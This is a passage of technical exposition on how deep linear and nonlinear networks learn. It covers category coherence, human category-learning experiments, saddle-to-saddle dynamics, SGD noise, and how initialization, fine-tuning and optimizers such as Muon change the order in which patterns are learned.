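Real properties are messier than those in textbook examples. Some dogs don't bark, and many combinations of properties, such as being red and unable to swim, define a group that isn't a natural category. Saxe and colleagues therefore worked out when a network can find a category hidden among unrelated items and properties.

Suppose there are $N_o$ objects and $N_f$ features, and a category consists of $K_o$ of the objects and $K_f$ of the features. Inside the category, each feature occurs with probability $p$, and everywhere else with a lower probability $q$. The category's coherence is

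$$C = \mathrm{SNR} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how much more common the features are inside the category, relative to their random variation outside it. If $C$ is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category, because the category does not stand out from the modes produced by coincidences among unrelated features. Above 1, the network recovers the category more accurately as $C$ increases. This result describes the average case for large data sets.

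Saxe and colleagues call the threshold "strikingly permissive". Their example has 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, with a category of 40 objects and 40 features and an SNR of 1. An SNR of 1 could mean that each feature occurs in 40% of the category's members and 10% of all other objects. The coherence is 1,600/1,265, or about 1.26, so the category is above the threshold, and they say the network can easily learn it. "Easily" is generous, because the formula in their supplement gives a correlation of only about 0.43 between the learned feature pattern and the true one. If the features occurred in 70% of the members, the coherence would be 5.1 and the correlation about 0.88.

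The calculation also answers an old objection to defining categories by shared features, which is that one has to know a category's members to know which features matter, and vice versa. A deep linear network learns both together, because every mode pairs a pattern over items with a pattern over properties.

### When a middle level comes first

People often prefer categories of intermediate breadth, which psychologists call basic-level categories. People learn the word "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin", and they recognize a pictured object fastest at that level. This looks like a counterexample to broad-first learning.

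Saxe and colleagues reply that both findings could be true, because studies of naming usually involve older children and adults, whereas much of the evidence for broad-first learning comes from infants who do not yet speak. They add that people hear some names more often than others. But they acknowledge that these replies don't explain all the results, because people still often learn the middle level first in experiments with artificial categories where the experimenters control how often each name occurs.

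Their third answer is that the middle level can be the strongest in the data. For a tree with independent mutations, the broadest contrast is always the strongest. The order can change if neighbouring categories tend to have opposite properties, making their similarity negative. This strengthens the contrast between them and weakens the broader category that contains both.

Take eight items, with two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers. Let the similarity be 0.6 within each of these pairs, −0.2 between birds and fish and between trees and flowers, and 0 between animals and plants. The squared strengths are then proportional to

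- 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2 for animal against plant,
- 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.0 for bird against fish or tree against flower,
- 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the two members of a pair.

In a regular tree, the network learns to tell birds from fish before it learns to tell animals from plants only if birds resemble fish less than they resemble plants. An experimenter could build artificial categories like that, but the living things a child meets are unlikely to be related this way, so the statistics of the environment may not fully explain the basic level.

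### Experiments with people

Child development suggested that broad categories are learned first, but researchers cannot control everything a child has already seen. Rubruck, Saxe and Summerfield (2023), in *Learning Dynamics of Semantic Knowledge in Humans and Neural Networks*, therefore taught 49 adults invented facts about planets. On each trial, participants saw a planet, chose three properties and received full feedback. As in the canary example, all the planets shared one property, two other properties each applied to half of them, and each planet also had a property of its own.

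Participants learned the top level fastest and were nearly perfect on it in the later blocks. They also did better on the middle level than on the unique properties, even though a unique property identifies its item best. The second result is more informative, because the top property was correct on every trial, so people could choose it without knowing anything about categories. The gaps between levels did not change significantly over the eight blocks, so the experiment supports an advantage for broad properties more clearly than it supports learning in separate steps. Rubruck and colleagues also compared the participants' answers with those of linear and nonlinear networks, and the closest matches were networks that started from small weights.

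Networks may go through an even earlier stage, before they learn any categories. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) studied the best answer a learner can give while ignoring the input. For squared error, this is the average of all the right answers, which is what the first mode produces in the canary example. That mode comes first because everything in the example grows. Without the growing property, the constant mode and the animal–plant mode would both have a strength of √3, and the network would learn them together.

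Most practical networks also have bias terms, adjustable numbers that a layer adds whatever the input is. A bias works like an extra input that is always on, and it strengthens the constant mode. Rubruck and colleagues proved that under a symmetry condition on the data, this mode is then the strongest and a deep linear network learns it first. They saw the same early stage in nonlinear convolutional networks trained on images of handwritten digits. It appeared even without bias terms, because images of different digits have a lot in common. The stage disappeared when the researchers removed the correlations between different digits by placing each kind in its own area of a larger image.

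Ten human participants learned which three plants grew on each of eight planets, in daily sessions of about an hour over three days. Some plants grew on several planets. The main measure was how often participants correctly left a plant unselected, calculated separately for each level of the hierarchy. Someone who answers from overall frequencies will choose the widespread plants too often, so this score should drop at the top level early on. It did in both the networks and the people. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern.

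This is good evidence that people start from overall frequencies, but weaker evidence that they learn like deep networks. The drop also occurs, more briefly, in one-matrix networks with bias terms, and Rubruck and colleagues thought the human curves looked more like the curves from those networks. They also could not determine whether the effect in people came from something like a bias term or from similarities among the pictures.

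*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a parallel to the false belief about salmon. In the experiment, 207 people learned to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. One feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. Sixty-three participants saw all the bugs mixed together from the start. In the first of five blocks, their accuracy on the two exceptions was 44% (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%). This was worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because they had begun to apply the rule to bugs that broke it. By the third block, 48% were following the rule alone and 25% were following the rule with its exceptions. In the final test, 44% had mastered both the rule and its exceptions.

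The order of the examples also mattered. When exceptions became more common during training, 65% of participants mastered both the rule and the exceptions, compared with 19% when exceptions became rarer. Rubruck and colleagues trained one nonlinear network per participant, using the exact sequence of bugs that participant saw, and found a similar mix of strategies. However, some of the resemblance comes from their tuning of the networks' step size and noise to match human accuracy.

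A deep linear network would learn the rule but keep getting the exceptions wrong. The exceptions depend on a combination of the other two features, and neither feature correlates with the right answer on its own.

### Objections from developmental psychology

The nonlinear models of Rogers and McClelland drew critical commentaries in 2008, and most of the criticisms also apply to the linear theory because it uses the same modelling strategy. Marcus and Keil (2008) called the models "seriously underconstrained, importantly incomplete, and psychologically implausible". The exact solution partly answers the charge of being underconstrained, because it leaves the modeller few settings to adjust when the initial weights are small. But the modeller still decides which items and properties to include, and the example of the brightly coloured canary shows how much one such choice can matter.

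Other critics doubted that networks were needed. *Structured models of semantic cognition* (2008) argued that models with explicit taxonomies can account for many of the same findings and seem more likely to give immediate insight, although the two approaches might turn out to be compatible. Saxe and colleagues later argued that they are. They generated data from several kinds of structure, including clusters, trees, rings and orderings, and calculated how a deep linear network would learn each one. The same network learns all of them without being given a list of possible structures, which the rival models they discuss need in advance.

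It is also debatable what these networks model. Snedeker (2008) pointed out in *Reading Semantic Cognition as a theory of concepts* that the network simulates conceptual change if the concepts are the patterns in its hidden layer, but only learns facts about a fixed set of concepts if they are its inputs and outputs. Progressive differentiation fits the hidden-layer reading, since "canary" is the same input throughout training and only its hidden-layer pattern changes. *Semantic cognition or data mining?* (2008) went further and argued that such networks perform statistical categorization, which requires no grasp of meaning. The linear theory makes this objection easier to argue, because the network ends up computing a singular value decomposition, a standard tool of data analysis. The predicted order of learning could still be right whether or not the network understands anything.

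Majid and Huettig (2008), in *A crosslinguistic perspective on semantic cognition*, observed that languages divide up the same domain with different names, and doubted that properties occurring together could explain this. Adding the words themselves to the list of properties would make the modes differ between languages, but it would put the naming pattern into the data without explaining where it came from.

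*Some suggested additions to the semantic cognition model* (2008) praised the account of early concepts but found that it left out biases in attention and the difference between fast and slow learning. The linear theory assumes slow learning, but a person can remember a fact after hearing it once. Saxe and colleagues partly answer this by adjusting only the new weights when the oak gains a new property, but they don't explain how a learner would know which weights to leave alone. They concede that what their model can capture "barely scratch[es] the surface of semantic cognition", and they list causal reasoning, understanding other minds and sensitivity to context among the abilities that need a nonlinear network.

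## Plateaus, sudden drops and saddle points

When a deep linear network starts from small weights, its error stays almost level for a while, drops, levels off at a lower value and drops again. This pattern follows from the S-shaped curves of the separate modes, since each drop is one mode climbing to its full strength. But those curves came from an exact solution that needs specially aligned starting weights. A geometric account explains the level stretches as periods when the weights are near a saddle point, and researchers have partly extended it to networks whose equations nobody can solve. They call the pattern saddle-to-saddle learning.

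### A staircase with three steps

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and the data have three modes, of strengths 3, 2 and 1. If the network has learned amounts $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ of them, its loss (here half the squared error) is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(3-u_1)^2 + (2-u_2)^2 + (1-u_3)^2\right].$$

At the start all three amounts are close to zero, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(9+4+1) = 7$. Learning the strongest mode lowers the loss by 4.5, the next by 2, and the last by 0.5. The table also shows when the next mode reaches half its strength for two starting values $u_0$, calculated with the formula for two weight matrices.

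| Modes learned so far | Loss | Next mode at half strength, $u_0 = 10^{-6}$ | Next mode at half strength, $u_0 = 10^{-20}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2.49τ | 7.86τ |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.63τ | 11.69τ |
| 3 and 2 | 0.5 | 6.91τ | 23.03τ |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 0 | – | – |

With the larger starting value, the upper steps are hard to see. The mode of strength 3 reaches 90% of its target only about 0.2τ before the mode of strength 2 reaches 10% of its target, so the loss barely levels off at 2.5. With the smaller starting value, the gap between these two points is about 2.9τ, and the curve looks like a staircase.

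Each level of the staircase above zero is one of the saddle points that Baldi and Hornik described. At the level of 2.5, the network has learned the strongest mode completely and the other two not at all. The weights of the missing modes are zero, so they cannot start to grow. The network's map here has rank one, meaning it contains a single mode, and no other rank-one map has a lower loss.

To find the way down, give a missing mode of strength $s$ two tiny weights, $a$ and $b$. Its share of the loss is then

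$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 - s\,ab.$$

This falls if $a$ and $b$ have the same sign and rises if they have opposite signs, so the point is a saddle. As the loss falls, each weight grows at a rate proportional to $s$ times the size of the other, so both grow like $e^{st/\tau}$. All the missing modes grow at once, but a mode of strength 2 has twice the exponent of a mode of strength 1. If the weights start small enough, the stronger mode reaches full size while the weaker one is still negligible, and the network arrives near the next saddle instead of going straight to the minimum.

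### What has a proof and what is a conjecture

This argument relies on the modes already being separate. With ordinary random initial weights they are mixed, so it is not obvious that training will still approach the saddles. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) drew every weight from a normal distribution, multiplied them all by a factor α, and studied the path of gradient flow as α approaches zero. They allowed any smooth convex measure of error and did not require uncorrelated inputs or balanced layers.

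Their theorem covers the first stage of training. For squared error, the gradient at the origin (where all weights are zero) is proportional to the input-output correlation matrix. If that matrix has a single strongest mode, the network leaves the origin along the path that a network with one hidden unit per layer would take, up to a rotation of the hidden units. It then comes close to a second saddle, where every weight matrix has rank one. With two or three weight matrices, this happens with probability one. With more, they proved only that the probability is at least one half, because they could not rule out training getting stuck at the origin or at another saddle connected to it.

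Depth also changes how long the network stays near the origin. With two weight matrices, this time grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights, so making those weights ten times smaller adds a fixed amount of time. With $L > 2$ matrices, the time grows like $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$, so the same reduction multiplies it by 10 for three matrices and by 100 for four.

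Everything after the second saddle is a conjecture in their paper. They expect the network to keep visiting saddles of higher and higher rank until it reaches a minimum. This would be a greedy search, in which training fits the data as well as it can with one hidden unit per layer, then with two, and stops at the first width that is enough. They name two obstacles to a proof. A random start guarantees that the network leaves the origin in a typical direction, but it may approach the next saddle along an atypical direction and not escape in the expected way. And in networks with more than two weight matrices, the loss surface around the later saddles is shaped differently from the surface around the origin, so the same proof does not carry over.

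Their experiments fit the conjecture. They trained a network with four weight matrices and 100 units in each hidden layer to complete a 10-by-10 table made up of three modes. The loss plateaued three times, as expected if the network passes saddles of rank zero, one and two.

The whole staircase has been proved for two weight matrices, but the proof requires a special initialization. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) state the result for uncorrelated inputs in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, and credit earlier work for the main idea. The output layer starts at exactly zero, and the input layer starts as random vectors at right angles to one another, all of the same small length. Let ρ be half the square of that length. In the limit of small ρ, at time $c \ln(1/\rho)$ in units of τ, the network has learned every mode stronger than $1/(2c)$ and nothing of the weaker ones. For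 strengths 3, 2 and 1, the drops therefore come at times in the ratio 2 to 3 to 6, which the last column of the table already nearly matches.

Martin and colleagues also found that during the first plateau, while the loss stays at its starting value, the tiny weights turn towards the strongest modes of the data. The time this takes does not grow as the starting weights shrink, so if they are small enough, the turning finishes long before the loss moves. Earlier work had named this effect silent alignment. The remaining misalignment with the top modes shrinks at a rate set by the gap in strength to the next mode. When the gap is 1, as it is between strengths 3 and 2, the upper bound on the squared misalignment falls by a factor of about seven per unit of time. The weights can therefore change a good deal while the loss curve is flat, and someone who examined their directions could tell which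 mode the network would learn next.

### Wide networks that act like narrow ones

It is strange that a network with a hundred hidden units should behave as if it had one, and later as if it had two. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer an explanation for many kinds of network at once. They describe a layer as a sum over units. A unit is a neuron in an ordinary network, a filter in a convolutional network for images, or an attention head in a transformer, the design behind most language models. (An attention head combines information from different positions in a text.)

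The explanation starts with fixed points, where the gradient is zero. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has reached the best solution it can express, and we add a second unit whose weights are all zero. For most common kinds of unit, the wider network computes the same thing, and its gradient is still zero. If the units are linear or ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), the new unit can also have nonzero weights. For example, we can give it half the old unit's incoming and outgoing weights, then reduce the old unit's outgoing weights by a quarter to compensate. The narrow network's best solution is usually a saddle point in the wider network, because the two units could do better if they became different. Every wide network therefore contains the solutions of all narrower networks of the same kind as fixed points.

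The paper then shows that paths connect these points. Two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal for the rest of training. A unit with zero weights stays at zero, and in linear and ReLU networks, units with proportional weights stay proportional. Each such relationship defines an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once it is there. On an invariant manifold, the network acts as if it had fewer units. If training leaves a saddle close to the manifold with one more effective unit, it moves toward a good solution on that manifold, which is the next saddle.

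Zhang and colleagues proved that the fixed points and manifolds exist for deep networks as well as shallow ones. Their explanation of why training stays close to these points and manifolds is partly heuristic, covers only two-layer networks, and differs between architectures.

In linear networks, this happens because the modes in the data differ in strength. Near the origin, the part of every unit's weights that points along a mode of strength $s$ grows like $e^{st/\tau}$. If the weights start at size $\varepsilon$, then when the strongest mode reaches a size of about 1, a weaker mode has reached only about $\varepsilon^{1 - s_2/s_1}$. With $\varepsilon$ equal to one millionth, that is 0.01 for strengths 3 and 2, and 0.0001 for strengths 3 and 1. All the units therefore turn towards the same mode, so the weight matrix has rank one even though every unit is active.

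Linear attention, a simplified attention layer without the usual normalising step, behaves differently. Each unit's contribution to the output is a product of three weights instead of two, so near the origin a unit's speed depends on the square of its size. The simplest equation of this kind is $dv/dt = v^2$, with the solution

$$v(t) = \frac{1}{1/v(0) - t}.$$

If two units start at 0.02 and 0.01, the larger one reaches 1 at time 49, when the smaller one has only reached 0.0196. Under exponential growth at equal rates, the smaller one would have reached 0.5. A chance difference in the starting weights is enough to make one unit grow while the others stay small, even if nothing in the data favors learning one thing before another.

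The two explanations make different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations with three modes. Adding units made little difference to the linear network, because all its units move together. In linear attention, the extra units shortened the plateaus, because the largest starting values lie closer together when there are more units. Making the three modes more equal in strength shortened the plateaus in both networks. When the strengths were exactly equal, the linear network kept only its first plateau and then learned all three modes at once, while linear attention still learned in stages.

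Plateaus and drops alone do not prove that a network is learning the strongest patterns in its data first, because in linear attention they would appear even if all the patterns were equally strong.

In a third set of simulations, increasing the size of the random starting weights gradually shortened the plateaus in both networks, although at intermediate sizes the solutions still became more complex roughly in order. Plateaus can also occur without small starting weights. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large low-rank weights plus a small disturbance, which put it close to an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. The loss fell quickly at first and then showed plateaus.

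Their theory also predicts that some networks should not behave this way. The main example is a two-layer network with the tanh function. Such a network starts out nearly linear and leaves the origin with weights of rank one. But doubling the input of tanh does not double its output, so two units with proportional incoming weights compute functions that are not multiples of each other, and training does not keep their weights proportional. Rank-one weights therefore do not form an invariant manifold, and nothing guides the network to the saddle with one effective unit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks "probably do not have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general".

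The tanh network that Saxe and colleagues trained in 2013 followed the linear curves, but its task needed no nonlinearity. The counterexample matters for tasks that do need nonlinearity, and it shows that a network can behave like a linear one as it leaves the first saddle and still not follow the rest of the linear theory. When Zhang and colleagues replaced tanh(x) with x·tanh(x), which behaves like a square near zero, the network did learn in stages, with one unit growing at a time.

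### Leaving the first saddle in deep nonlinear networks

Most networks in practical use are deep and nonlinear, and for these the theory mostly covers only the first escape from a saddle. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied how a deep ReLU network leaves the origin. The ReLU function has a kink at zero, so they could not use the curvature of the loss surface there. Instead, they used the fact that doubling every weight in a network with $L$ layers multiplies its output by $2^L$. This let them treat the direction of the weights separately from their overall size. Near the origin, the direction settles first, and then the weights grow explosively in that direction.

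In the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers of a ReLU network are provably close to rank one. In layer ℓ, counting from the input, the singular values other than the largest contribute at most a fraction of order $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ to the sum of squared singular values. The ReLU also has less effect in deeper layers, so these layers act almost linearly. The guarantee is loose, because it applies only beyond a certain number of layers and halving the bound takes four times the depth.

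A six-layer network trained on the MNIST digits showed the pattern more clearly than the bound requires. After the network first escaped a saddle point, every layer had one dominant singular value, which stood out most in layers four to six. A second dominant singular value appeared towards the end of training.

The early layers of a ReLU network can behave in ways that the linear theory doesn't describe. Bantzis and colleagues studied a network with three weight matrices on eight points spaced evenly around a circle, with targets alternating between +1 and −1. The fastest escape direction with rank-one weights has a speed of about 0.41, but they found one with a speed of 0.5 whose first layer has rank two. In their simulations, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction. A deep linear network would learn nothing from these points, because the alternating targets make every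 entry of the input-output correlation matrix zero. That matrix therefore can't be used to predict the direction in which the ReLU network escapes.

What happens after the first escape is again a conjecture for these networks. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) studied later saddles where some neurons have almost no weight, in networks that obey a scaling rule of this kind. They proved that if training starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time while the small weights settle on a direction. In their experiments, the network then moved to another saddle of the same type, but they could not prove this step. They describe saddle-to-saddle learning over the whole of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves a saddle-to-saddle theorem for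 the special case in which all training inputs are at right angles to one another. The theorem also requires, among other conditions, that there are no ties over which step comes next.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long the first plateau lasts in networks with smooth nonlinear activation functions such as tanh. The first $r$ layers start small, at size $\varepsilon$, and the others start at ordinary size. The plateau's length does not depend on $\varepsilon$ if $r$ is 1, grows like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ if $r$ is 2, and like $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ if $r$ is 3 or more. These are the same laws as for deep linear networks, with the number of small layers in place of the total number of layers. Adding layers of ordinary size changes the plateau's length by at most a constant factor.

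Rawal and DeWeese studied networks with a single output, where the target was a sum of several nonlinear features, each depending on a different direction in the input. They proved that the network picks up all these features together, in fixed proportions, as it leaves the saddle. This happens because the network is nearly linear at this stage, and with one output the input-output correlation matrix has a single row and so only one mode. Any separation between the features must come later, through nonlinear effects that the theory doesn't cover. The theory also doesn't apply when the correlation matrix is zero, as it is for tasks like predicting the sign of a product of random numbers.

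### Noise that peaks in the middle of a drop

All these results assume gradient flow. The noise of stochastic gradient descent left the order of the modes unchanged in the simulations described earlier, and the same paper, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, derives how strong that noise is along each mode. It assumes uncorrelated inputs from a normal distribution, fresh examples at every step, and layers that are balanced and aligned with the modes. If the labels contain no errors, the variance of the noise in the learned amount $u$ is proportional to

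$$(s-u)^2\, u^{4(L-1)/L}.$$

With two weight matrices this is simply $[u(s-u)]^2$. It is close to zero at the start, returns to zero when the mode is complete, and is largest at $u = s/2$. With four matrices the expression becomes $(s-u)^2 u^3$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $3(s-u) = 2u$, so the peak is at $u = 0.6s$. For any depth, the same calculation puts it at

$$u = \frac{2(L-1)}{3L-2}\, s,$$

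which never exceeds two thirds of the full strength.

The paper concludes from this that the noise can predict when the network will have fully learned a mode, and the noise does peak before that point. But the peak comes too late to warn of the drop itself. Under gradient flow, a mode grows at a speed proportional to $u^{2-2/L}(s-u)$, and the variance of the noise is proportional to the square of that speed. The noise therefore peaks in the middle of the drop, when the mode is growing fastest and will soon be fully learned. During the plateau there is almost nothing to detect. When a network with two weight matrices has learned 1% of a mode, the variance is only 0.16% of its peak value. Measuring the noise along a mode also requires already knowing the mode.

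Label errors make the signal worse by adding noise that does not vanish when the network has fully learned the mode. This noise moves the peak later. With two weight matrices, the peak moves from $s/2$ towards $3s/4$ as the standard deviation of the label errors rises to half the strength of the mode. Above that level, there is no peak. Weak modes lose their peak first, although an observer has to wait longest for the network to learn them.

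In the simulations, the measured noise followed the formula well even though the layers were not perfectly balanced or aligned. The continuous equation behind the formula predicted the order of events much better than their timing. In one comparison, actual stochastic gradient descent needed about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the equation needed about 30.

### Sudden drops, phase transitions and test scores

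Writers on neural networks sometimes call any abrupt improvement a phase transition. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's state as a condition such as temperature passes a critical value, as when water freezes. The change is perfectly sharp only in a system with infinitely many particles, and is more gradual in finite ones.

Unlike a phase transition, a drop in a deep linear network happens without any outside condition passing a critical value, since only time changes during training. Each mode follows a smooth curve that looks sudden only because it comes after a long wait, and making the system larger can remove the sharpness. When Martin and colleagues let the number of modes grow in proportion to the size of the network, with strengths that fill a continuous range, the separate steps merge into a front that moves steadily from strong modes to weak ones, and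 the loss falls smoothly. The order is as strict as before, so a smooth loss curve is not evidence against learning in order.

Jacot and colleagues use the term "phase transition" in a sense closer to its meaning in physics. They compared very wide networks whose starting weights have different variances. If the variance shrinks more slowly than one over the width, the network starts very close to a minimum and far from every saddle. If it shrinks faster, the network starts very close to a saddle and far from every minimum. The switch is sharp only in the limit of infinite width, and it concerns where training begins rather than a moment during training.

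A jump can also come from the way a test is scored. A network with a single weight matrix that learns a mode of strength 1 from zero has no plateau, and its error falls fastest at the beginning. But if a test counts an answer as correct only when the learned amount passes 0.9, the score is zero until time 2.30τ and perfect afterwards, even though the network learns smoothly throughout.

Changing the pass mark helps distinguish the two cases. In the network with one matrix, raising the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99 moves the jump from 0.69τ to 4.61τ, almost seven times as late. In a network with two matrices and a starting value of $10^{-20}$, the same change moves the jump from 23.0τ to 25.3τ, only 10% later.

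## What can change the order

The strongest-first rule assumes small starting weights, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and plain gradient descent. Few networks in use meet all these conditions. Some departures from them only make the order less distinct, while others reverse it.

### Head starts

A large enough head start can outweigh a difference in strength. With two weight matrices and a starting value of 0.001, modes of strength 3 and 1 are half-learned at 1.33τ and 3.45τ. If the weaker mode starts at 0.1 instead, it takes only

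$$\frac{\tau}{2}\ln\left(\frac{1}{0.1} - 1\right) = 1.10\,\tau,$$

and the weaker mode comes first. The break-even starting value is about 0.065.

This reversal is only partial because the two learning curves cross, so the order depends on the threshold for counting a mode as learned. The stronger mode climbs faster and overtakes the weaker one, reaching 90% of its strength at 1.70τ, compared with 2.20τ for the weaker mode. The weaker mode would have to start above 0.23 to reach 90% first.

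A head start of this size usually comes from earlier training, not from small random weights.

### Rich and lazy regimes

Large starting weights can also remove the order without favoring any particular mode. In what researchers call the rich regime of training, the network's internal representations change substantially and come to reflect the task. In the lazy regime, they hardly change, and the network fits the data through small adjustments to its starting weights. Small starting weights usually lead to rich learning and large ones to lazy learning, but the balance between layers also matters.

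Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the two-layer equations for a whole range of balances. For a single mode, let $a$ be the length of its weights in the first layer and $b$ their length in the second. Gradient flow keeps $\lambda = b^2 - a^2$ constant. Since $(a^2+b^2)^2 = \lambda^2 + 4u^2$, the learned amount $u = ab$ obeys

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4u^2}\;(s-u).$$

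With $\lambda = 0$ and a positive start, this is the logistic equation, in which strong modes are learned first. When $|\lambda|$ is large, the square root is almost constant, and every mode approaches its final value at the same rate $|\lambda|/\tau$, as in a network with one weight matrix. The table gives half-learning times when one layer starts at zero, so $u$ also starts at zero.

| Imbalance λ | Strength 3 | Strength 1 |
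|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.07τ | 2.64τ |
| 0.2 | 0.68τ | 1.45τ |
| 2 | 0.27τ | 0.33τ |
| 20 | 0.035τ | 0.035τ |

Dominé and colleagues prove that LeCun initialization, a common way of drawing random weights, produces nearly this kind of uniform imbalance in very wide networks.

The imbalance also affects how the hidden layer represents items after training. With $\lambda = 0$, the squared length of a mode's input weights ends up equal to the mode's strength, so strong distinctions separate items more than weak ones. If the input layer is much larger, with $\lambda = -20$, the squared lengths end up nearly equal, at 20.4 for strength 3 and 20.05 for strength 1. In the example with four living things, the canary would then be about as far from the salmon as from the oak, even though the network's answers are all correct.

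A network can form structured representations without learning its concepts one after another, so finding such representations after training is not evidence of ordered learning. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues, 2022) showed this by training networks on a small family tree of living things from three kinds of starting weights: small random, large random, and large but balanced between the layers. All three networks learned the same answers. Only the small start produced a staircase in the loss, but the large balanced start also ended with hidden representations that matched the tree. From a large balanced start, modes of different strengths can be learned almost together. For example, if modes of strength 3 and 1 both start at 10, far above their targets, they cover half the distance to those targets at 0.044τ and 0.048τ.

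When the starting weights are of intermediate size, an input pattern can at first be linked to the wrong output pattern. Braun and colleagues found that training may strengthen this link before removing it. In a small case they solved exactly, the wrong link peaked at about the time the correct one was half-learned.

### Starting from a trained network

Developers usually pretrain a large model on a broad data set, then fine-tune it on a smaller, more specific one. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so the statistics of the new data cannot determine the order alone. A pattern that is weak in the new data can appear before a stronger one if the model has already partly learned it. Forecasting what will appear during fine-tuning, including dispositions, therefore requires measuring the starting network as well as the data.

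Prior learning can also slow a mode down. Suppose a network has learned the four living things, and new data then swap the properties of canary and salmon. The animal–plant mode is unaffected. The bird–fish mode keeps its patterns and strength but changes sign, so the network starts at $u = -1$ when the target is 1. With balanced layers, $a$ and $b$ are equal in size and opposite in sign. Gradient flow shrinks both toward zero at the same speed, and the network gets stuck at a saddle point. Braun and colleagues proved this for exact gradient flow. In their simulations, rounding errors pushed the weights off the saddle after a long delay.

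A small imbalance prevents the trap. If $\lambda$ is not zero, $a$ and $b$ cannot both be zero at once, so one of them changes sign and then both grow. With $\lambda = 0.02$, relearning the swapped mode to half its strength takes 4.95τ, compared with 2.64τ for a network that starts from zero.

Having learned a similar structure before did not help either. Braun and colleagues first trained a network on a three-level tree of eight living things, then on a new tree that grouped the same items by color. The network learned the new tree no faster than one that started with random weights of similar size. They also showed that, once a balanced linear network has fully learned a second task, its error on the first depends only on how much the two tasks' input-output correlation matrices differ. They could therefore predict forgetting before training began, but the predictions failed for networks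 with tanh or ReLU units, whose layers quickly became unbalanced.

Dominé and colleagues also rebalanced two-layer linear networks after pretraining, and found that networks with a larger $\lambda$ fine-tuned faster and performed better. By the equation above, a larger $\lambda$ also makes the modes' learning times more alike. They connect their finding to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains the product of two thin matrices added to them. LoRA normally starts with one of these matrices at zero and the other random, much like the starts in the table. The size of the random matrix's entries should then partly determine how strictly an adapter learns strong patterns first, although the nonlinear model around it could change this.

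### Unequal and correlated inputs

If inputs vary by different amounts, the network learns more quickly about the ones that vary more. Suppose each mode has its own input variance $q$, and $m$ is the amount of the mode in the correct input-output map. If the modes don't interact, then

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2q\,u\,(m-u).$$

If two modes both start at 0.001, one with $m = 1$ and $q = 4$ is half-learned at 0.86τ, and one with $m = 3$ and $q = 1$ at 1.33τ. The input-output correlation matrix gives the right order, because its singular values are $mq$, or 4 and 3. The correct map alone gives the opposite order, because the second mode has the larger $m$.

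The directions in which the inputs vary usually do not match the modes, and this can change the content of each stage. If lemons appear four times as often as oranges in the fruit example, the strongest input pattern changes from an equal mix of the two fruits to about $(0.98, 0.20)$, which is almost entirely lemon. The network's outputs for the lemon then initially grow about five times as fast as those for the orange. With a rank-one map, the network's best answers are a sourness of 1.87 and a sweetness of 1.21 for the lemon, and 1.62 and 1.05 for the orange. These values replace the 1.5 for everything in the "citrus fruit" stage, so the orange now gets an answer suited to lemons.

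Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) worked out one such case in detail in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*. Their network has two layers and a single output, and its inputs vary much more along one direction than along the others. With one output there is only one mode, so the standard theory predicts one S-shaped rise, but they found two phases. In the first, the weights grow along the input-output correlation, with the usual plateau and drop in the loss. In the second, the weights turn to correct the error left from the first phase, at a pace set by the input variance in the missing direction.

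In their main example, one direction has 21 times the variance of the others, but its coefficient in the correct rule is only 0.3, compared with 0.95 for a second direction. Their equations give coefficients of about 0.31 and 0.05 after the first phase. By then the network has removed about 70% of the squared error but learned almost nothing about the second direction, which matters more to the correct rule. In the second phase, the loss falls smoothly, without another plateau, because the weights are no longer small.

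Their analysis covers only one unusual direction and small starting weights. No exact solution is known for general inputs, and Martin and colleagues point out that the order may then depend on the path training takes, in which case nobody could predict it from the data before training.

### Muon and equal-sized updates

The order also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain gradient descent takes larger steps along modes with larger gradients, so the network learns strong modes sooner. Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes this difference in step size. It takes a layer's update matrix, which includes some momentum from earlier steps, and replaces all its nonzero singular values with values close to 1. This keeps the directions of the update but moves the layer about equally far along each.

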